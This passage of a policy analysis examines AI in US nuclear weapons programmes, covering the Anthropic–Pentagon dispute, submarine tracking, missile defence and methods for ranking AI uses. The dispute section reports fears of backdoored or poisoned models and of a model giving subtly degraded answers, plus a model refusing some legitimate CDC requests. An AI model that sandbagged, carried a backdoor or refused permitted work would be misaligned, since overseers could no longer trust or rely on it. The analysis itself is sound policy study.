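Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Techdirt reported that Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations before its general release, and that Microsoft engineers raced to fix the weaknesses it found in their code. In August 2026 OpenAI offered approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, because ordinary models were refusing many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute has used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. A similar search might have found the mistake that Zero Energy's expert builders missed.

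In its 2026 report on AI and nuclear risk, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government try lower-risk uses of AI first, such as finding security flaws. A model can report flaws without being given permission to change anything. An engineer can check each report, and a false one wastes only some of the engineer's time.

Early access to closed models gives defenders a head start. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. During those months, defenders can use a closed model to look for flaws, while most attackers can't run one as capable without safeguards. A hostile state might not have to wait, because it could steal a closed model or find a way round its safeguards.

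Even seven months is short for a weapons programme that has to recertify each repair. Flaws are easiest to deal with before certification, and most of Sentinel's code was still unwritten at GAO's last review. Programmers could have a model check the remaining code as they write it. Much of that code is sensitive, so the model would have to run on an isolated network. Security staff would have to guard the model closely, because an intruder who gained control of it could also use it to find flaws.

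### Dependence on companies

Williams, NNSA's administrator, said that the agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that industry now spends far more on AI than the government does. According to FedScoop, he told an Amazon event that NNSA could no longer take five to seven years to buy something. He said that AI is advancing fastest in industry, and that a government project built separately would be out of date by the time it was finished.

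Williams is probably right about the speed, but it leaves NNSA in an unfamiliar position. The government directed the development of nuclear weapons from the beginning and kept control of the results, whereas companies with other customers control the development of frontier models.

A company may retire a model while a laboratory still relies on it. If the model runs on the company's servers, the laboratory loses it. A copy on the laboratory's own computer will keep working as before, though the company may stop helping with faults. Replacing a model is a bigger step than an ordinary software update. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that a new Claude model replaces the old one completely, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use.

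Warheads stay in use much longer than AI models. If engineers use a model in 2027 to justify a part that stays in the stockpile until 2060, their successors may need to repeat the work. The laboratory should therefore keep the model's weights, the instructions it was given and the software needed to run it, and make sure its contract allows this. It should also confirm the result with its own physics code, which no supplier can withdraw.

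### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, NNSA suddenly lost access to one of its suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

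On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

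Within days, NNSA had told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and had issued stop-work orders to the company. NNSA had to stop because of a government order in a dispute between Anthropic and another department, not because the company had switched anything off.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo, writing that the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors. He feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, citing its suggestion that officials could call to request an exception to its limits. Hegseth argued more broadly that no company should have a veto over lawful military decisions.

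Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the government. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company presented evidence that it couldn't see, change or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits on use.

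The Pentagon then stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned version in future. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no real reason to expect sabotage. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model.

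A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. This law covers interference by "any person", whereas the one in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depends on the company's actions rather than its motives.

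The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, while the California ruling still blocks the wider ban. The appeals ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government, so it doesn't by itself prevent NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

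The appeals court's concern about training has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A warhead designer could have similar trouble with any public model trained not to help with nuclear weapons. But refusals are easy to notice, and testers can find most of them by trying typical requests before the model enters service.

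A model that gave slightly worse answers would be much harder to detect than one that refused. Any supplier's model could do this, even if the supplier accepted all the government's terms, so excluding Anthropic doesn't remove the risk. Testing every new model thoroughly, whoever made it, would protect a laboratory more. The laboratory could also keep a second company's model installed and tested, so its engineers could keep working after another stop-work order.

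## How AI could change what the new forces must withstand

The new missiles and submarines could work as designed and still fail to deter an attack if a rival used AI to find and destroy them before they launched. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher Nikita Lalwani said that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides kept that ability. The Columbia submarines are expected to serve through 2084, so their designers have to guess what sensors a rival will have by then.

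### Why hiding might stop working

Silos can't move, and rivals know where they are. Nuclear powers therefore hide part of their arsenals, mostly on submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on launchers that travel by road.

People who think AI threatens these forces point first to the falling price of sensors. Satellites, drones and underwater microphones produce far more data than analysts can study, but AI could combine faint signals from many of them to pick out a submarine or a launcher. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would still have to track every hidden weapon in real time, destroy them all within minutes, hit the silos almost directly, and shoot down any missiles that survived. In a crisis, a leader who believed this was possible might be tempted to strike first, and so might a leader who feared being attacked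 this way.

Governments and their advisers take seriously the possibility that mobile launchers and submarines could become easier to find. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing who report growing Chinese and Russian worry that mobile launchers could be tracked. It also cites a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore that recommended a road-mobile American missile in case submarines become easier to find.

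### Mobile missiles

Above ground, sensors are multiplying. Canada's first radar satellite, launched in 1995, cost about $840 million in 2022 dollars and could show details 8 metres across. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that the Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each that show details of 25 centimetres. Radar matters because cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which coincide over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could monitor the Earth's whole surface.

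Recognising a launcher is harder than photographing it. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a classifier that mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. With 100,000 other vehicles per launcher, there would still be ten false targets for each real one. The defender can also make launchers harder to identify. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, and AI can now generate fake radio traffic for decoys.

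In 2021 or earlier, the US Air Force trained a classifier to find a single missile viewed at an angle. When tested on several missiles viewed from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. Classifiers have improved since then, but a country can hide its best decoys until a war, so an attacker's developers will have no examples to train on.

A correctly identified launcher can still move before a missile reaches it. A long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be 30 kilometres away after half an hour. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and several dozen if it could leave the road. Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would help, but the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles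 to receive them, for fear that an enemy would interfere.

These difficulties apply only once the launchers have left their bases. Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, as pimpale points out in the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so a surprise attack might not require any tracking. The dangerous use of AI may therefore be to spot crews preparing to leave, because an attacker would then know it had little time left to strike before the launchers dispersed.

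The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, so its own plans depend much more on whether rivals can find submarines.

### How many sensors an ocean needs

Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in a patrol area *A*, and each underwater sensor can detect it out to a range *r*. Each sensor covers a circle, so the number needed is roughly:

*N* = *A* / (π*r*²)

A patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 8,000 sensors with a range of 20 kilometres. If AI doubled the range by picking fainter sounds out of the noise, each sensor would cover four times the area and about 2,000 would be enough. The circles that the sensors cover have to overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about a fifth to both figures.

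| Sensor range | 3 million km² | 10 million km² | 300 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 38,000 | 127,000 | 3.8 million |
| 20 km | 2,400 | 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 40 km | 600 | 2,000 | 60,000 |

The smallest area is a rough estimate of the patrol area of Russia's missile submarines, and also of China's. It comes from *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), the most detailed recent study of submarine tracking. The largest, from Fetter and Sankaran, is the area from which American submarines could reach targets in Russia, which covers most of the world's ocean. Stefanick puts the area that American submarines actually use in the tens of millions of square kilometres.

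Because range is squared in the formula, a modest gain in range greatly reduces the number of sensors needed. This is the best argument for worrying about AI. Doubling the range, however, is a large gain. If sound spreads equally in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor with twice the range must recognise a signal a quarter as strong.

The number of sensors needed to cover an area is inversely proportional to the square of their detection range, so shorter ranges make submarines harder to find. Submarines are getting quieter, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas will shorten detection ranges in most of the areas it studied. If the range fell by a fifth, from 20 to 16 kilometres, covering the same area would take more than 12,000 sensors instead of 8,000.

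### From a contact to an attack

The formula counts a submarine as found once it enters a circle. A real sensor must repeatedly classify sounds as either a submarine or background noise. If each of 2,000 sensors makes 1,000 such classifications an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in a million, the network will report 48 false contacts a day. An operator can make the software less sensitive, but that shortens the detection range that AI was meant to extend.

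Tracking software links contacts into a track when they could come from one moving vessel. False contacts can line up by chance and form a track that looks the same as a real one. Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false contacts, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Better AI could raise that threshold by rejecting more false contacts, but it can't recover information that the sensors never collected. The defender can cheaply add false contacts by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

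Then the attacker has to get a weapon there. If the nearest aircraft is two hours away and the submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres when the aircraft arrives. The attacker also has to succeed against every submarine at once. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

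A navy could use moving hunters instead of a fixed network. In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines, each in a known area of 600,000 square kilometres. Two hunters share each area, travel at 10 kilometres an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometres on either side. They cover 400 square kilometres an hour between them, so they need *T* = 63 days to cover the area once. But their target moves too and may slip into water they have already searched. The chance of finding it by time *t* is then:

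*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

It takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and still only 77 per cent after 180. Doubling the detection range would halve these times, because each moving hunter would sweep a strip twice as wide. A fixed network would gain more from the same increase. Stefanick assumes no decoys, false alarms or attacks on the hunters.

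Hunters do much better when they know where a submarine must pass. The Miyako Strait, one of China's main routes to the Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide, so seven sensors with a range of 20 kilometres could span it. Hunters could also wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it leaves.

### Whose submarines are vulnerable

Where a submarine operates and how quiet its engines are therefore matter more than general claims about "transparent oceans". *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that China's submarine force probably wouldn't survive, because its boats are far noisier than American and Russian ones and American forces could confine them to waters near home. Stefanick is less sure, and quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer who doubted that the Navy could reliably find Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. The waters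 near China are also where it can most easily lay its own mines and sensors.

China is trying to build a network that would find American submarines. Its "Transparent Ocean" plan would link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and AI would combine their data in what Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a congressional commission that the system was still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent, but that the system could over time threaten American attack submarines near Taiwan. American missile submarines don't need to go there.

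Others expect faster change. The engineer David Stupples forecasts that AI could help make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times, which also reports Chinese articles claiming that such a system would cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that this would require many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds.

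The most recent technical study supports the sceptics. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the gains were incremental. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

This is good news for the Columbia programme's early years. Stefanick's forecast, though, covers "the next 20 years and beyond", and the last Columbia will still be at sea almost 40 years after those 20 have passed. AI could help a rival design and build cheap sensors as well as interpret their data. Stefanick calculates that following submarines with underwater drones across 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, because each can quietly signal only a short distance to the next.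 The strongest reassurance is that a rival can't hide a project of that size, so the United States could jam, deceive or destroy parts of the fleet. Chinese naval writers recommend much the same against the American undersea network, according to Erickson (2025).

### AI in missile defence

A rival that missed a few submarines might hope to shoot down their missiles. Today's defences are far too small for this. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, if the misses were independent, but the stock would run out after 11 warheads. The essay argues that AI could cut costs enough to make 100,000 orbiting interceptors affordable.

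Interceptors in orbit would try to hit a missile during its first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines are burning and before it releases warheads and decoys. At any moment, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that ratio, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place.

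In theory, such a constellation would seriously threaten the 16 missiles a Columbia submarine carries. But missiles that burn out faster require many times more interceptors. If each missile required five times as many, the same constellation could stop only about 12 launched together.

In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that the space-based defence President Trump wants for the United States would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and interceptors would have to be replaced as they fell out of orbit. They also conclude that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. A Russian or Chinese constellation would face the same problems against American missiles.

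AI could improve existing missile defences by telling warheads from decoys, but designers would have to train it without seeing the enemy's best countermeasures. In the 1991 Gulf War, incoming missiles broke up in flight, and their debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers made eleven software changes before the system worked properly, and they would not have time to do that in a nuclear war.

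If a rival did build a large defence, American missiles might have to burn out faster, carry more decoys, or release warheads that manoeuvre. Gliding warheads fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, well below the 100-kilometre minimum altitude of the American interceptors that work in space. Russia and China are developing gliding weapons, probably for this reason. Each change has drawbacks. Decoys take up weight that could carry warheads, and a manoeuvring warhead has to withstand forces and heating that its nuclear package may never have been exposed to in the old tests. The United States developed manoeuvring warheads in the 1970s but didn't deploy them, because it decided that it could get past Soviet defences without them. Doing the engineering and then waiting to deploy is a sensible way to handle an uncertain threat.

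### Tailored weapons and the arms-race dispute

Williams sees speed as the answer to surprises like these. In his War on the Rocks article, he argues that the agency should devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record" quickly enough to influence what rivals decide. He calls this a "capabilities race" in science and manufacturing, not an arms race. He argues that rivals have less reason to seek an advantage from new nuclear weapons if the United States can field a tailored weapon quickly.

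There is some logic in this. Suppose a rival spends ten years developing a weapon that gives it an advantage until the United States responds. The advantage may be worth the money if the response takes 12 years, but a five-year response would cut its duration by more than half. For this to deter the rival, it must believe the United States can respond that quickly and be unable to match that speed.

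Critics would expect the rival to speed up as well. If two countries each needed five years instead of 12 to respond to the other, 30 years would allow six full responses instead of two. Rivals also can't easily tell whether a country will use a factory only to respond or to move first. Williams makes this harder by asking for both the new weapons and the capacity to build them.

Su and colleagues define arms-race stability as the absence of an incentive to build up a nuclear force. They describe how Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads each, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. Countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack can also add silos or prepare to launch on warning. Launching on warning leaves leaders less time to decide. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) similarly argues that a country can offset a rival's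 better reconnaissance and tracking by building more weapons.

These examples concern defences and tracking rather than fast production, so they don't refute Williams directly. But his argument needs a case of a rival dropping a weapon because the United States could copy or counter it quickly. He offers none, and the Aires Tide test vehicle can't provide one. On present evidence, the critics of building tailored weapons in advance have the stronger argument. Keeping the ability to build them is easier to defend, particularly if the United States says what would lead it to use that ability.

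Producing warheads quickly also does little for survivability. If a rival learned to find submarines, a new warhead would be as exposed as the old one on the same boat.

### When to revise a programme

A body such as the Nuclear Weapons Council will hear many claims that AI has made a weapon obsolete. It can ask how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the threat were real than if it were not. Chinese writers might claim 5 per cent survivability whether or not their network worked, so the claim is weak evidence. The construction of 100,000 underwater drones would be stronger evidence, because nobody would build that many unintentionally.

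| Evidence | Weight | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast, or a laboratory record for sensor sensitivity | Low | Test the idea at sea |
| American hunters using the best AI repeatedly find American submarines in trials | High | Change patrol areas and tactics, add decoys |
| A rival mass-produces long-range underwater drones or lays sensors far from home | High, even before the network works | Prepare jamming, start work on another way to base missiles |
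| A rival puts thousands of interceptors in orbit | High | Add decoys, develop faster or manoeuvring missiles |

The trials are the most useful, because the United States controls them and can repeat them with each new generation of AI. Their organisers should report false contacts as well as detections, and the hunters shouldn't know the submarine's route. One detection would prove little, but if the average detection range doubled across several seasons and oceans, the Navy would have to redo its coverage calculations.

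Decisions about how to respond should depend on timing as much as on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a rival needs eight years to build a sensor network and American intelligence notices after two, leaving the United States six years to respond. It could change tactics in one year and build decoys in three, so it can safely wait for firm evidence before doing either. A new mobile missile might take 12 years, so starting only when the network is noticed would leave a gap of six years. That justifies some early design work on a mobile missile, as the Livermore paper's proposal would require, but not yet the cost of building one.

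Redesigning the Columbia would probably be a poor use of the time. Stefanick expects changes to submarine design over the next 20 years to shorten detection ranges only slightly, and considers careful maintenance more important. The Council could also decide now to stop paying for the mobile missile if ten years of trials show no useful gain in detection range and no rival has started building a large network, since the money would then do more good elsewhere.

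## Methods for ranking and reviewing uses of AI

Officials can't examine every use of AI in the nuclear arsenal with the same care, so they need a way to decide which uses to examine most closely. Several groups have proposed methods, which measure different things. The groups agree about the easiest cases, but some disagree sharply about tools that advise leaders.

### Six criteria

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, starts by setting aside the extremes. Nobody seriously proposes letting a computer decide to launch, and nobody minds if a word processor completes a word in a report about missiles. For everything in between, a use of AI is less risky if:

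1. its mistakes would do little harm;
2. companies are pursuing something similar, so the military can learn from them;
3. people have enough time to review the output;
4. people can check the output against a clear truth;
5. the rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails;
6. something independent of the AI can limit the worst consequences.

Three uses show how the criteria work: software that schedules missile maintenance, a surrogate model of an ageing warhead, and software that combines, or fuses, satellite and radar data into one warning.

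| Criterion | Maintenance scheduling | Warhead-ageing surrogate | Fusion of warning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial equivalent | Yes, in airlines | Partly: manufacturers use surrogates, but not for warheads | Partly: driverless cars fuse sensor data |
| Time for review | Yes, days or weeks | Yes, months | No, minutes |
| Clear truth | Yes, technicians can inspect the part | Partly: the physics code, but not an exploding warhead | Partly: test launches, but not a real attack |
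| Works without the AI | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Yes, with the physics code | Only if officers still see each sensor's data |
| Limits on the worst outcome | Yes, spare parts | Partly: other warhead types | Only if leaders can wait |

Maintenance meets all six, the surrogate fully meets two, and fusion fully meets none. Lin argues that an AI system fusing all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly what the sensors would report during one. That depends on the design, since software with its own direct connection to each satellite and radar site might have found that they had detected nothing, as the officers did.

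The answers also vary between countries. In the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A Pakistani officer might have no time to check the output of fusion software, even if an American officer using the same software had several minutes. Lin also argues that the same warning software would be less risky in a country that had no silo-based missiles to launch in a hurry.

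### Categories, tests and tiers

Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting sorted uses of AI by function into eight categories: research and development, situation monitoring (including early warning), decision-making, planning, communications, diagnostics and maintenance, force management (such as training and logistics), and force direction. Force direction ranges from more resilient communications to fully automatic launch, so the category alone is little help in judging risk. The experts advised officials to specify the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk.

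The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo proposes a framework of tests. Testers would measure how often a model confabulates on realistic data, watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack it with known methods. NNSA, STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices and DARPA would write the framework, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. Classifiers and surrogate models don't confabulate, so the framework would need an equivalent test for their errors.

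The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, has sorted the risks in two ways. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, placed five uses on a chart of benefit against risk and coloured each by its likely effect on stability between nuclear powers. The chart puts reliable communications at the safe end and automatic retaliation at the dangerous end. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia, later led NNSA. A later NTI report by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) sorts risks by the kind of harm: new weaknesses in nuclear forces, new paths to nuclear use, and the spread of weapons to more states or to terrorists. This method can include dangers that a list of a country's own tools would leave out, such as a rival's submarine-hunting AI.

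Su and colleagues at SIPRI also look beyond a country's own nuclear systems to threats against its retaliatory forces and AI in non-nuclear weapons. They suggest that regulators borrow the structure of the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier civilian uses, but they don't say which nuclear uses belong in which risk tier.

Austin Long of MIT, formerly the Joint Staff's deputy director for strategic stability, ranked uses of AI by both risk and benefit in a paper for the February 2026 meeting. The table compares his ratings with the others.

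| Method | Maintenance scheduling | Warhead-ageing surrogate | Fusion of warning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's criteria | Meets all six | Fully meets two | Fully meets none |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 memo | Not rated | Lower risk, apart from leaks | Much higher stakes |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 report | Lower risk | Possibly lower risk | May make accidental error more likely |
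| Long | Low risk, clear benefit | Substantial benefit for design, risk not rated | Some benefit, modest risk of false alarms |
| Hruby and Miller | Not rated | Not rated | Real benefit, risk needs close study |

Maintenance ranks near the safe end in every method that rates it. Long is less worried about fusion than the others because he compares it with the current process, which is already highly automated and can also raise false alarms. The six criteria don't include this comparison. Both approaches are useful because a new tool can improve on the current process and still be dangerous.

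Experts disagree most about tools that advise leaders. In 2021 Hruby and Miller considered decision support relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. The experts who met in 2026 thought it could present "extreme risks". This may be partly because the category now covers different tools. In 2021 it mostly meant software that combined reports or displayed options. General-purpose models that could argue for a course of action came later.

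The methods also give different results for a proposal in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026). Peters, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate. By Lin's criteria, the lack of time pressure makes this use fairly safe, but it is also fairly risky because nobody can check a prediction about an enemy's intentions against a clear truth.

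### When a low-risk tool feeds a serious decision

A ranking that considers each tool separately can miss what happens to its output. The 2025 memo rates AI models of warhead ageing as lower-risk partly because the work stays largely inside the Department of Energy. But the results can go into the annual assessment for the President of whether a warhead needs an explosive test. If a surrogate model wrongly predicted serious ageing and nobody checked it against the physics code, the error could help end the testing moratorium. If the model failed to predict real ageing, the United States could keep faulty warheads for years.

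A single maintenance error can also cause many failures, because one schedule applies to a whole force. Suppose the software recommends replacing a part every seven years instead of every five, and this raises each missile's chance of failing from 1 to 5 per cent. In a force of 400 missiles, the expected number of failures rises from 4 to 20. Technicians might not find out for years, because most of the missiles never fly.

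Some of the tools that matter most are built for conventional forces. Hruby and Miller warn that a wrong analysis could pass from conventional military software into nuclear command. The Pentagon is deliberately connecting the two. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nuclear command systems and the new network for conventional forces would have to inform each other. An analysis tool that the Army had tested for conventional battles could then influence a nuclear decision without being reviewed for nuclear use. Lin gives the example of an AI system with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear attack was coming.

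One way to rank AI tools is by the most serious decision their output can affect. Security officers classify documents this way, so a report that quotes one top-secret sentence becomes top secret. But almost everything in a nuclear arsenal eventually affects a launch decision, so this rule would rate nearly every tool high-risk and be little help in ranking them. Reviewers could lower a tool's rating where someone checks its output against independent evidence before passing it on. For example, if a technician inspects each missile before reporting it ready, the report relies on the inspection rather than the scheduling software's prediction.

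### How uses widen

A tool can also take on more serious work over time, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "function creep". Long's paper describes how this could happen to the binder of nuclear options that accompanies the President. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to other databases. Later, software could be added to predict what the President was trying to find out, and finally to recommend actions and list their advantages and drawbacks. Long considers each step potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before. Officials who compare each version only with the previous one would not assess the whole change from the binder to the AI adviser.

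Something similar has already happened in conventional war. According to Hruby and Miller, Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in using AI to process surveillance images and video. By 2026 a system called Maven was helping American forces strike targets in Iran. Officials may well have reviewed each expansion, but they would have learned little about the risks of the 2026 system from an assessment of the 2017 experiment.

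The 2026 report recommends reviews, which it calls "firebreaks", before a tool takes on a more sensitive task. These work only if somebody notices that the task has changed. An agency could list the triggers in advance, such as a new group of users, a new source of data, less time for review or fewer people checking. Having fewer people checking would trigger a review even if the software stayed the same. In 2020, for example, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should supervise missile detection rather than make each decision, so that the system could work at machine speed.

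It is especially easy to widen the uses of a general-purpose model. Maintenance-scheduling software can't assess an attack without a lot of new programming, but anyone with access to a frontier model can ask it a new kind of question. An agency should therefore approve particular uses of a model rather than the model as a whole, and regularly read a sample of what people ask it.

### Fail-safe reviews

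Firebreaks apply to one tool at a time, whereas a fail-safe review examines nuclear systems together for the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, so it is more likely to find dangerous connections between them. The idea comes from Senator Sam Nunn, who prompted the first American review. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney directed that review, and an advisory committee produced the final report in 1992. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, Nunn proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state carry out its own review.

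Congress ordered a new American review in December 2021. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the law required an independent advisory committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The Pentagon described the scope as the weapons, their command systems, and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. Warning fusion clearly falls within that scope, and maintenance software might count as a "related system". A surrogate model used at a weapons laboratory is harder to place, because it affects a weapon's reliability without being part of the weapon.

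The review finished in 2024, 32 years after the first. At that interval, the next would report in 2056, after the AI in use had changed many times. OpenAI's o3 arrived at Los Alamos in 2025, so the committee couldn't have examined how the laboratory uses it. A major new model, or a new connection between conventional and nuclear systems, should trigger at least a partial review before the next full one.

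In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued for a new kind of review in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that people can adequately test and validate the technology. She also points out that AI interacts across nuclear systems, so reviewers can't examine it as they would a single piece of hardware.

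The assumptions fail more for some systems than for others. The switches and locks inside a warhead still behave as designed, and engineers can test them, whatever software the planners use. A maintenance scheduler may behave unexpectedly, but technicians can check it. The assumptions are weakest for systems that give warnings and advice, where an officer may formally make the decision but have only an AI assessment to base it on. Reviewers would therefore learn more from watching crews handle false warnings than from confirming that the rules require a human to decide. Su and colleagues also want future reviews to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

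Fail-safe reviews have a practical advantage over treaties because a country can review its own systems without negotiating or letting anyone in. Lin argues that no country could verify a treaty limit on military AI, because an inspector can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined state could disguise that code. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, calls global fail-safe measures the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear blunders. In February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards.

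So far the effort abroad has consisted mainly of workshops with non-governmental groups in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. The European Leadership Network (2025) urges France and Britain to go first because American willingness to reduce risks is uncertain, but admits that Russia and China might not be as open in return. Reciprocity matters less here than in arms control, because a French review that found a dangerous fault would make France and its rivals safer even if no other country held a review.

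### What an ordering can and can't do

None of these methods produces a numerical estimate of the risk of a use. Lin says the six criteria have no common unit, so officials can only count how many a use meets and judge its relative risk. Hruby and Miller's chart has no numbers on its axes.

Counting criteria can mislead, because it gives them equal weight. Suppose one use fails only on commercial experience and clear truth, and another fails only on stakes and limits to the worst outcome. Each meets four criteria, but the second could be far more dangerous. A ranking needs no weights if one use meets every criterion that another meets, and at least one more. The three cases here can be ranked this way, because maintenance does at least as well as the surrogate on every criterion, and the surrogate does at least as well as fusion. Other uses often can't be, since six yes-or-no criteria allow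 64 combinations, and only 665 of the 2,016 pairs of combinations (about a third) can be ranked without weights.

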